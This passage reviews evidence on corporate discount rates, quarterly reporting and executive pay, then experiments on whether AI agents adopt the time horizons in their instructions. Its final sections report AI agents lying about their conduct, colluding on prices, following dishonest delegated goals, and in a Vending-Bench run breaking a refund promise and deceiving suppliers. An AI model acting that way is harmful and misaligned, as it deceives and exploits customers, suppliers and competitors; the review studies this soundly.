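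The evidence on shortages of money is contradictory. Kellogg Insight reports that companies with trouble raising funds added less to their cost of capital, but Gormsen and Huber found that such companies added more. In 2016 the pipeline company Kinder Morgan said it required a 15% return because it wanted to fund projects and dividends from its own cash flow. Of the possible explanations, a shortage of money should worry a supplier most, because a company short of cash has a good reason to prefer $300,000 now to a larger sum later.

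Some of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital comes from habit. Companies rarely change their hurdle rates, and only about a third of the rates had changed after three to four years. As the cost of capital fell, the average gap in the United States grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. Companies with little market power did lower their hurdle rates, while those with more market power could leave them unchanged. In this respect, competition made companies behave more patiently.

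An older survey suggests that companies use the same high rate even when none of the good reasons for it applies. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, asked 200 large corporations how they valued the tax deductions they receive as their equipment ages. These deductions have a size known in advance, require no management, and carry little risk as long as the company has profits to tax. In theory, companies should discount them at close to the rate on safe loans. They typically used about 15%. At 15%, a deduction that saves $100 of tax in five years is worth about $50 today, compared with $78 at 5%.

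### Applying these rates to promises

In the castings example, where breaking the promise would save $300,000, the manufacturer's reputational stake depends on which rate it applies:

| Rate | Reputational stake |
|---|---|
| 8.4% (average cost of capital) | $1.19 million |
| 11.5% (average hurdle rate, all overhead counted) | $870,000 |
| 15.7% (average stated hurdle rate) | $637,000 |
| 47% (Stein's model, main example) | $213,000 |

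A company would keep the promise at every rate except the last. It would keep it even at 27.5%, which only about one in twenty of the stated hurdle rates exceeded. If companies treated promises like other investments, they would keep many of them to protect their reputations.

Two of the reasons for high hurdle rates also apply poorly to promises. Keeping an existing supplier probably takes less of a manager's time than finding a new one. The value of waiting may even be a reason to keep a promise, because a company can still break it later but cannot easily undo a breach. A company's effective rate for promises could therefore be lower than its hurdle rate. But the tax deductions suggest that it may use the hurdle rate anyway, and it could write that rate into its AI agent's instructions.

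The larger uncertainty is whether a manager would make the calculation at all. Senior executives set hurdle rates for projects that need their approval, but a purchasing manager can break a promise to a supplier without requesting any funds. Her effective discount rate depends more on her quarterly target, and the 21-point drop in the survey of finance executives suggests that such a target can override a company's usual standards. Graham and colleagues asked about spending and projects, not broken promises, and the conference-call data end in 2021, before companies made much use of AI agents. An average of 11% to 16% is a reasonable estimate of the rate at which large companies discount ordinary investments, but it may be much too low for a promise that a manager can break on her own in the last week of a quarter.

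## Natural experiments on quarterly reporting, earnings targets and pay

Unlike surveys of what executives say they might do, natural experiments show what companies did when an outside event put more pressure on some of them than on others. The event might be a new reporting rule or the date when a chief executive becomes free to sell her shares. Researchers compare the affected companies with similar unaffected ones, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that both groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

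### Does frequent reporting shorten horizons?

Suppose a manufacturer spends an extra $300,000 in February to keep a supplier happy and recovers the money in May. A half-year report would show no loss, but a first-quarter report would show the whole cost and none of the return. In a model by Gigler and colleagues (2014), frequent reporting can push managers towards projects with quick results for this kind of reason, although it also discourages projects that would lose money.

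American companies have had to file quarterly reports since 1970. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which proposes to relax that rule, companies had to file one semiannual report a year between 1955 and 1970. Some reported more often than the rules required, so companies moved from annual to semiannual to quarterly reports at different times. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) used the moves between 1950 and 1970 as a natural experiment, comparing the change in investment at companies that began to report more often with the change at companies that didn't.

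Yearly investment in fixed assets fell by roughly 1.5% to 2% of total assets relative to the comparison group. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is $15 million to $20 million a year. Sales growth and efficiency weakened afterwards, which fits myopia better than the alternative explanation that frequent reports had stopped managers from wasting money.

The main weakness is that many companies chose when to start reporting more often. A company running out of good projects might have done so to reassure its investors, and would have invested less anyway. Other work on the same period suggests that the choice mattered. In a study cited by the SEC, Butler and colleagues (2007) found that share prices reflected earnings sooner at companies that chose to report more often, but not at those that the 1970 rule compelled to do so.

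The UK began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) compared British companies that had to start reporting quarterly with those that already did. It found no significant effect on capital spending or R&D, and no significant rise in investment at companies that stopped quarterly reporting after 2014.

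Few companies stopped quarterly reporting at first. The Cato Institute, a think tank, reports that about 91% still published quarterly reports through the end of 2015, though about 40% of the largest hundred had returned to semiannual reports by 2017. With so few companies stopping early, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 2007 comparison is weakened by the financial crisis, which soon disrupted investment everywhere.

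The American and British results may both be right, because the reports were so different. British companies only had to describe important events and their general financial position, and Nallareddy and colleagues noted in the 2021 version of their study that many gave no sales or earnings figures at all. In Stein's model, a manager gains from raising current earnings because investors use them to forecast future earnings, so she can't gain this way from a report that omits earnings.

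The findings may also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies overproduced more and cut more discretionary spending when they had to move from semiannual to quarterly reports. Both raise current earnings. In Singapore, where only companies above a certain size had to report quarterly, Kajüter and colleagues (2019) found no sign of myopic investment just above the threshold, but the requirement reduced the value of smaller firms. The European result is more relevant to promises, because discretionary spending is closer than spending on factories to what a company spends on keeping its word.

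More frequent reports can also make investors more patient. Fu and colleagues (2012) found that American companies that reported more often between 1951 and 1973 had a lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders require. This can be consistent with the fall in investment that Kraft and colleagues found, because in Stein's model more patient investors can make a manager more short-sighted.

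### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies file one semiannual report a year, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. They would still file an annual report and announce certain important events as they happened. The SEC estimates that a company would spend $132,000 a year on the new form, compared with $330,000 on quarterly reports. It argues that the best frequency differs between companies, that managers could put the time they save to better use, and that more companies might list their shares if reporting cost less.

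Longer horizons are a possible benefit of less frequent reporting, but the SEC calls the evidence mixed and doubts that the change would affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. It also says that executive pay or companies' own earnings forecasts may contribute more to short-termism. The castings promise shows why the effect might be small. Keeping the promise costs money at once and pays off over years, so even a half-year report would show a large cost and very little return.

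FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, supports the proposal, arguing that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. Some accounting academics support it for another reason. They point out that most companies announce their earnings before filing the quarterly report, and that share prices then barely react to the filing (letter published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). If companies kept making these announcements, investors would lose little, but managers would face much the same pressure as before.

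Most objections concern information. Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the comments, lists fears that insiders would have longer to trade on private information, that small investors would suffer most, and that auditors would find errors later. Some commenters also doubted the savings, because many lenders require quarterly figures whatever the SEC does. CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, argues that short-termism, if it exists, probably has several causes that fewer reports may not remove. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, sees no reason to expect more listings while the government keeps making it easier to raise money privately.

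By the 6 July deadline, Goodwin counted more than 63,000 individual letters on the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal, about 99% of them opposed, and over 66,000 signatures on form letters. By 8 August the number of letters had passed 170,000, with 99.5% against (Roland, 2026, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). That figure comes from a tracker by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, which uses language models to classify the letters. Two different models agreed on 96.4% of a test set of 137 letters (Zach, 2026, *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)*). Because opinion is so lopsided, a few classification errors would hardly change the overall result.

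However, people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample. A January 2026 survey of investment professionals showed a smaller majority. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that 62% of more than 2,500 respondents opposed replacing quarterly reports with semiannual ones, and about 70% opposed letting companies choose. These professionals use the reports but don't pay to prepare them.

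The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, has proposed to remove a practical obstacle to semiannual reporting. When a company sells securities, its auditor usually gives the banks involved a comfort letter, which can state that the auditor knows of no adverse change in certain figures since the last accounts. An auditor can currently give this assurance only within 135 days of the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) explains that up to 274 days could pass between a semiannual reporter's half-year date and its annual report. The board's proposal of 3 November would extend the limit to the company's next filing deadline. Comments are due by 4 January 2027.

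The SEC had not adopted a final rule on semiannual reporting by late November 2026. Its staff were still meeting interested groups on 2 November, according to the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026). On 23 November, A&O Shearman still described semiannual reporting as a proposal in *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), and expected final rules on some of the agency's main projects in early 2027. The next day, a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

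If the rule takes effect, companies may be slow to use it, as British companies were. Investors may suspect bad news when a company stops reporting quarterly. The SEC also warns that a company that keeps reporting quarterly could not easily convince investors that it would continue.

### Shares about to vest and forecasts about to be missed

Studies of pay address more directly whose discount rate governs decisions. Companies often pay executives in shares and options that vest, or become theirs to sell, only after several years, so when a block vests depends mostly on a decision made years before. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) used these vesting dates in *Equity Vesting and Investment* to study chief executives at roughly 2,000 listed American companies from 2006 to 2010.

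R&D and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. In an earlier version of the study, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vesting equity reduced R&D growth by about 0.1% of total assets, which was more than a third of average R&D growth.

A company's investors and opportunities don't change because its chief executive's shares vest, so if its investment changes when they vest, her horizon must have some influence on its decisions. In Stein's model, vesting corresponds to her selling a larger fraction of her shares, which raises her hurdle rate. The study supports the direction of this effect but does not estimate its size.

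Its main weakness is that boards may have expected certain projects to finish around the time the shares vested, in which case spending would have slowed anyway. The chief executive may also have cut projects that weren't worth funding, but later work makes this explanation less reassuring. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found that companies bought back more shares and made more acquisitions when equity was vesting, and that their stock did worse over the following years.

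Buybacks can also help a company meet an earnings forecast it would otherwise miss. Suppose a company will earn $49.5 million this quarter and has 50 million shares, so its earnings per share will be 99 cents. Analysts expect a dollar. If the company buys back 500,000 shares early enough in the quarter, the same profit comes to a dollar a share. At $60 each, the shares cost $30 million, which the company can no longer spend on anything else.

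*The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) compared companies that would have narrowly missed an earnings forecast without a buyback with companies that would have narrowly met it. The two groups should be very similar, but the first was much more likely to buy back shares. Over the next four quarters, these buybacks were associated with reductions of about 10% in capital spending, 5% in employment and 3% in R&D. The comparison is strong for companies close to a forecast but provides little evidence about companies far from one. It also doesn't establish that the lost investment was worth making.

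Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, estimated how such decisions affect the whole economy. Listed American companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower R&D growth than those that just missed, and managers who just missed received lower pay. Terry then built a model in which pressure to meet targets restrains managers who would otherwise overspend for their own benefit. Shareholders may therefore want the pressure, even though other companies could have learned from the lost R&D. In the model, the pressure slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and reduces welfare by about 1%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions much more than the comparison of companies near their forecasts does.

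Comparisons of public and private companies show a much larger gap. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) matched American companies by size and industry during the 2000s. The private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year, against about 4% for the public ones, and raised investment more when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as the signal-jamming account predicts.

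But companies choose whether to list, and a private company may differ from a public one in ways that size and industry don't capture. The data also left out R&D. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman et al., 2021) used tax returns instead and found that public companies invested more relative to their physical assets, mainly because of R&D. The comparison of public and private companies is therefore weaker evidence than the studies of vesting and forecasts, despite its larger effect.

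### What happens to customers and workers

Marketing is closer to reputation than R&D or factories are, because a company that neglects its customers may lose them only after several quarters. *Myopic Marketing Management* (Mizik and Jacobson, 2007) examined listed companies that were about to sell new shares and so had a particular reason to want a high share price. It identified those reporting both unusually high profits and unusually low marketing spending.

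This combination was more common around share sales than would be expected by chance. Investors did not mark down the companies' shares at the time, but over the following years those shares did worse than those of other companies that had sold stock. Investors in Stein's model see through the manager's behaviour, but here they apparently did not. The main weakness is that researchers had to infer the motive. Some companies may have found cheaper ways to reach customers, or had so much demand that they needed less advertising.

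The existing shareholders may have wanted these cuts. Suppose a company saves $5 million by cutting marketing just before it sells new shares that will make up a tenth of its stock. If investors treat 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit as permanent and discount at 10%, they overvalue the company by $10 million. The buyers of the new shares therefore overpay by $1 million, and they will also bear a tenth of the lost future profits. The existing shareholders gain $6 million, which is the $5 million saved plus the $1 million overpaid, and bear nine-tenths of the loss. They benefit if the cut destroys less than about $6.7 million of future profit. A supplier or customer of such a company could therefore face an impatient principal even if the managers had no personal interest in the share price.

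*An Investigation of Earnings Management through Marketing Actions* (2011) allows a rough calculation of an effective discount rate. Chapman and Steenburgh combined supermarket sales records with the accounts of soup manufacturers. The manufacturers ran about twice as many promotions at the end of their financial year, when they had more reason to raise earnings. Shoppers stocked up on cheap soup and then bought less. Chapman and Steenburgh estimated that promotions could raise a quarter's net income by up to 5%, but lower the next quarter's by about 7.5%.

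A company that accepts this exchange gives up $1.50 next quarter for each dollar it gets now, which is an effective discount rate of 50% a quarter, or about 400% a year. That rate does not necessarily apply to everything the company does, because the sums are limited and a manager who is desperate to finish the year well may discount normally once the year ends.

The difference matters a great deal for the castings supplier, whose goodwill is worth $25,000 a quarter. If the purchasing manager discounts every quarter at 50%, the present value of that goodwill is $50,000, and she breaks the promise to save $300,000. If she discounts only the coming quarter at 50%, and everything after it at 10% a year, the present value is about $710,000, and she keeps the promise. Most of the goodwill arrives later, so pressure in a single quarter is not enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. However,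 if similar pressure returns at every deadline, and she gives little thought to what happens after the next one, she will act more as if she discounted every quarter at 50%.

Workplace safety is even closer to a promise, because employers undertake to look after their workers in many ways that no contract spells out. A company that skimps on training or maintenance may save money now but face the consequences later. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, matched the federal safety regulator's injury records for individual American workplaces with companies' earnings and analysts' forecasts.

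Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The higher rates came with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. If a surge in orders, rather than an attempt to meet a target, had raised workloads and injuries, it would also have raised profits, so injuries should have risen most at the companies that comfortably beat forecasts. Companies did not land near their forecasts at random, so some other difference between them could still explain part of the gap. The injury records are also yearly, so they cannot show whether accidents clustered in the last weeks of a quarter.

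The effect was smaller where injuries brought quicker or heavier consequences for the employer, such as at workplaces with a stronger union presence and companies whose insurance premiums rose more steeply after claims. It was also smaller at companies that did more business with the government, which can take its contracts elsewhere. Earnings pressure thus seems to do most harm where the injured party has little power to respond. This suggests, again by inference, that a large supplier that can halt deliveries tomorrow is safer than a small foundry that can only decline next year's order.

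### If companies are so impatient, why are profits high?

Sceptics look at the economy as a whole. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan (2018) pointed out that critics had been warning about short-termism since around 1980. If companies had spent decades sacrificing their future, their profits should have fallen by then. Instead, American corporate profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Share prices were also high relative to earnings, so investors didn't seem to expect a decline.

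Kaplan added a test based on venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies. If listed companies were neglecting good long-term projects, these funds should have been able to back those projects and earn exceptional returns year after year. On average they had not earned such returns, and venture capital had remained small compared with the stock market.

Roe (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Missing the Target*. R&D has grown relative to the American economy. Capital spending has weakened, but it has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets have less influence over companies. Buybacks haven't drained companies of cash, because many borrowed as they bought back shares. Investors paid very high prices for Amazon and other technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

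High profits don't rule out short-termism, because weaker competition or lower interest rates could raise profits by more than short-termism reduces them. The effect may also be too small to detect in the history of American profits. If growth is 0.05 percentage points lower each year, as in Terry's model, the economy is only about 2% smaller after 40 years than it would have been.

The sceptics' evidence on R&D and venture capital also concerns investment that companies report and that outsiders can replace. A venture fund can finance a technology that a listed company has neglected, but it cannot buy the goodwill between a manufacturer and its foundry or make up for maintenance that another company skipped. The evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that large companies apply anything like a 47% discount rate to all their decisions, but it has much less bearing on what managers do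 to suppliers and workers just before a deadline. The studies of marketing and injuries are more informative about that.

Roe also argues that people often blame short horizons for behavior that is actually selfish. A patient company may still pollute a river if other people bear the damage, and it may break a promise for the same reason. If the castings supplier's goodwill were worth only $10,000 a year to the manufacturer, its present value would be $200,000 even at a discount rate of 5%. A patient manufacturer would then still break its promise to save $300,000. Changing the manufacturer's reporting schedule or executive pay would not protect the supplier, but a deposit or an enforceable contract could.

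## Experiments on whether AI agents adopt the horizon they are given

The surveys and natural experiments concern human managers, who have their own impatience. A company that delegates purchasing to an AI agent might hope to set the agent's patience by putting a discount rate or a date in its instructions. In experiments, some language models act on such a number, while others hardly react to it. A principal's goals also seem to pass through an agent to the people it deals with, although the experiments on this provide much less evidence about time horizons.

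### Do models have time preferences of their own?

Psychologists often measure patience by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave choices of this kind to 12 models from six companies. In each trial, a model saw eight questions, each offering up to 20 cents soon or 20 cents in four weeks, and named the first question at which it chose the later payment. The researchers converted its answer into a discount factor for the wait, with possible values from 0.62 to 0.95.

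Some trials included the instruction "you need to be future-oriented", and others asked for a present-oriented answer. A model that followed both instructions fully would shift its discount factor by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both work through a problem before answering, came close. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial.

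The two responsive models also became less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster, and more patient when told to act as a finance minister. They chose patiently when told to act as an AI. None of the 12 models made different choices depending on whether it was told it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

The added instruction names an attitude but no discount rate. A model that has read many descriptions of prudent savers could follow it without weighing any payoffs, so a large shift shows that the model can play a patient character, but not how much it would give up today for a supplier's goodwill next year. The scale is also too coarse for business decisions. If the wait is three weeks, as in the researchers' sample question, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 140% a year, so the test cannot distinguish a model that discounts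 at 5% a year from one that discounts at 100%.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices. Its scoring formula assumes that a payment D days away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kD) of its value, where k measures impatience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. The models' k was three to eight times lower, which makes the same payment worth between $88 and $95.

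The models were patient compared with people answering questionnaires, but not compared with large companies. If the formula also holds over a full year, the models' effective discount rates are between 60% and 160%, whereas large companies typically require returns of 11% to 16% on investments. This extrapolation is rough because the questionnaire only covers delays of up to about six months. The models' preferences were also unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

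Deadlines are closer to what a purchasing manager would put in an agent's instructions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and set a deadline by which the choice had to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, still chose the later payment about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

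Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Even among these, the smaller Claude models appeared to follow a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons. A strong model would therefore take a definite meaning from an instruction to save money by the end of March, while a weak one might choose based on the order in which the options are listed.

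The researchers also tried to change Qwen3-4B's patience by altering the lists of numbers that its layers pass from one to the next as they process text. A simple classifier using the numbers at layer 26 could distinguish short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern to the numbers at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The reverse pattern made its advice read more like crisis management, and a stronger push in either direction degraded its writing. The same intervention had less effect at layer 26, which suggests that a model can represent a time horizon clearly without that information greatly influencing what it does.

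This is suggestive evidence from one small model and mainly one financial task. If the method works on other models and tasks, a company with access to its agent's internals could make the agent more impatient without changing its instructions, and a supplier that had checked those instructions would not notice the change.

A model's answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how it treats others. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models released in 2026 a set of one-off choices about money and the environment. The models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own in these choices, but gave the partner's earnings almost no weight when they played games with a partner. Abels and colleagues didn't run this comparison for patience, though their result is a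 good reason to observe models' behavior directly.

### Does a stated discount factor change conduct towards others?

In the clearest test, Zhu and colleagues had language models play their giving game, in which recipients published gossip about the givers. The giver lost 1 and the recipient gained 5, so the threshold was a discount factor of 0.2. Nine copies of a model played in 36 pairings, so each agent made only four decisions as a giver. The researchers ran the game five times for each combination of model and discount factor.

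They described every agent in its prompt as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and told it to maximise its discounted reward, stating the discount factor as a number. Discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 correspond to discount rates of 900%, 100% and 1% per round. In another version, with the factor at 0.99, they told the agents that play would end after 36 rounds. The other games also stopped after 36 rounds, but were presented to the agents as continuing indefinitely.

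The table gives the share of decisions in which the agents chose to give:

| Model | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.99, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
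| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

In theory, nobody should give in the first or last column, and everybody can give without losing out in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini follow this pattern closely. GPT-4o mini gives almost every time, whatever horizon it is given. The results in between are less certain. Qwen3-235B's 36%, for example, has a standard error of 21 percentage points because the five runs differed widely.

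For the first two models, the principal's stated horizon clearly determined how the agent treated others. A company could make o4-mini generous or selfish in this game by changing the discount factor or announcing an end date. Neither method would work with GPT-4o mini. A supplier might prefer to deal with such an agent, since an impatient principal couldn't easily make it selfish through the discount factor alone.

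The game doesn't cover the discount rates that matter most for ordinary business. A company that discounts at 5% a year and one that discounts at 50% both have discount factors far above 0.2, so the theory doesn't predict that they would behave differently in this game. Some models distinguished extreme impatience from moderate patience, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would distinguish a patient company from an impatient one.

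As the theory predicts, the four models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models never gave when there was no gossip, even at a discount factor of 0.99. A high discount factor led to giving only when news of a refusal could spread.

A simulated market in the same study is closer to the castings example. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers chose between a standard product and a more expensive customised one that was worth buying only from a good seller. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner supplied high quality 11% of the time. When buyers could publish reviews, this rose to 99%, and buyers chose the customised product in 95% of cases, up from 8%. GPT-4o mini, which had been very generous in the giving game, supplied high quality only 13% of the time even with reviews. A model's conduct in one setting may therefore be a poor guide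 to its conduct in another. Since Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor in the market, the result shows how reviews affect patient agents but not how they affect impatient ones.

A horizon can also depend on the hazard rate, here the chance that a game ends after each round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed against classic strategies such as grim trigger. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the game was likely to last, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced their moves.

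The companies' models still behaved very differently. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished hostile ones, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. A supplier that knew only the expected length of the relationship would therefore miss much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

Known end dates also affect how models play other games. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection as the end of ten-round games approached. Strict backward reasoning would have led them to defect from the first round. Many people also cooperate for a while in such games, so the models may have learned the pattern from accounts of human play.

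### Calculating with a discount factor or imitating patience

An agent may cooperate because it has compared the payoffs from keeping and breaking its word, or because it is imitating the patient tone of its instructions. The two kinds of agent can behave identically until the payoffs change. A phrase such as "think of the long term" may make the imitating agent cooperate even when breaking its word would have a higher payoff.

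The prompt in the gossip experiment separates imitating a description from using the discount factor, though Zhu and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. It described every agent as far-sighted, including those with a discount factor of 0.1, for which the future barely counts. An agent that responded only to the description should have given at every discount factor. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost never gave at 0.1, so they must have used the number. GPT-4o mini's behaviour is consistent with imitation, but also with a general habit of being agreeable.

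DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's written explanation also contains a calculation that can be checked. With a factor of 0.5, it put the value of giving at about 2 and the value of refusing at about −0.333. If everyone cooperates, a giver can expect

−1 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5² × 1 + … = (2.5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2,

which matches its first figure. The second is correct for an agent that refuses once, receives nothing from then on, and nevertheless goes back to giving:

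0 + 0 − 0.5² × 1 + 0 − 0.5⁴ × 1 − … = −0.25/0.75 = −0.333.

A sensible agent would stop giving once everyone had shunned it and would get 0 instead, but the model's conclusion is right either way. A written explanation doesn't prove what caused a choice, but here the arithmetic and the pattern of choices agree.

Poor reasoning can look like impatience. In one run with a factor of 0.99, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused to give on the grounds that others had no way to reward or punish it later, although it had been told that the recipient would publish a report. An agent that refuses for this reason while others are ready to cooperate acts like one that discounts at more than 400% per round. Its principal could lower this effective discount rate by explaining the rules better or by using a more capable model. Refusal isn't always a mistake, though, because an agent that expects everyone else to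 refuse has no reason to give, no matter how patient it is.

Mistakes of this kind can lead to lying. In another version of the game, agents could also publish reports of their own conduct. With the factor still at 0.99, Qwen3-235B never gave, and it reported its conduct truthfully only 36% of the time. In one case, its reasoning was that a false report was worth trying in the first round because nobody had a track record yet. With the same patient instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always gave and reported truthfully.

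Abels and colleagues build the distinction into a statistical model of choice, with one parameter for the discount factor and another for how often an agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that always looks only one step ahead makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of zero, even if it would care about later payoffs once it noticed them. The researchers estimate both parameters together with the agent's concern for others, because any of the three could explain a stingy decision.

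The games lasted one to five rounds, but the starting payoffs, the partner's strategy and other settings varied at the same time. The results pool games of different lengths, so they don't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. With so few rounds, it would also be hard to distinguish an agent that discounts heavily from one that plans badly.

Huynh and colleagues offer another way to check whether a model calculates. They multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. In their game T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2, so the discount factor needed for cooperation is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. Scaling all the payoffs equally leaves this threshold unchanged, so an agent that cared only about its own expected payoff would ignore the change. But the models' cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English sometimes affected their behavior as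 much as switching to another model. A company that tests its agent's patience on small orders in English may therefore learn little about how the agent will handle a large contract in Vietnamese.

### Does a principal's goal reach third parties?

A purchasing manager will probably give her agent a savings target and leave the rest to it, rather than tell it to break a promise. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people delegating a task that rewards cheating, such as reporting the result of a die roll that determines their pay. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to spell out what the machine should do.

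Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific warnings reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The experiments don't measure discounting, because a false report of a die roll is rewarded immediately and puts no continuing relationship at risk. They do suggest that delegating to a language model removes a safeguard, since the model would be less likely than a human buyer to refuse to cheat a supplier for an impatient manager.

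The personas that Abels and colleagues gave their agents show how closely an agent follows its principal's priorities. The personas described 24 combinations of concern for the agent's own earnings, the partner's earnings, equality and the environment. On a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own earnings) to 1 (caring only about the partner's), agents instructed to be purely selfish behaved as if they were at 0.05, and those instructed to be purely generous behaved as if they were at 0.93.

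Agents applied other priorities less consistently across games. Those told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about using up a common resource. None of the personas concerned patience. If instructions about patience have similarly uneven effects, the same instruction could produce a much shorter effective horizon in one negotiation than in another.

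Pricing experiments show that a long horizon can harm third parties. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had competing agents set prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Their prompts specified long-run profit as the goal but differed in emphasis, and seemingly harmless differences in wording substantially affected how high prices went. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

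Keeping prices high follows the same logic as keeping a promise. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a day at a high price. One could earn $80 for a day by undercutting the other, but a price war would then leave both with $20 a day. Undercutting is a mistake if the daily discount factor is above (80 − 50)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. A patient seller therefore keeps its price high, which benefits the other seller at the customers' expense. The experiment doesn't show how much the agents discounted, because a request for long-run profit doesn't specify a discount rate, and the wording that changed prices was more about strategy than time.

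In *Vending-Bench*, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine business. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs described runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and in a version with competing agents, it tried to get them to agree on common prices.

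The instruction sets a time limit but doesn't imply a high discount rate, so this behavior isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. A dollar counts the same whether it arrives in the second month or the eleventh, but counts for nothing if it arrives after the year ends. A supplier relationship worth $100 a month is therefore worth $1,000 to the agent with ten months left, and $100 with one month left. If the time limit were causing the misconduct, broken promises should become more common towards the end of the year.

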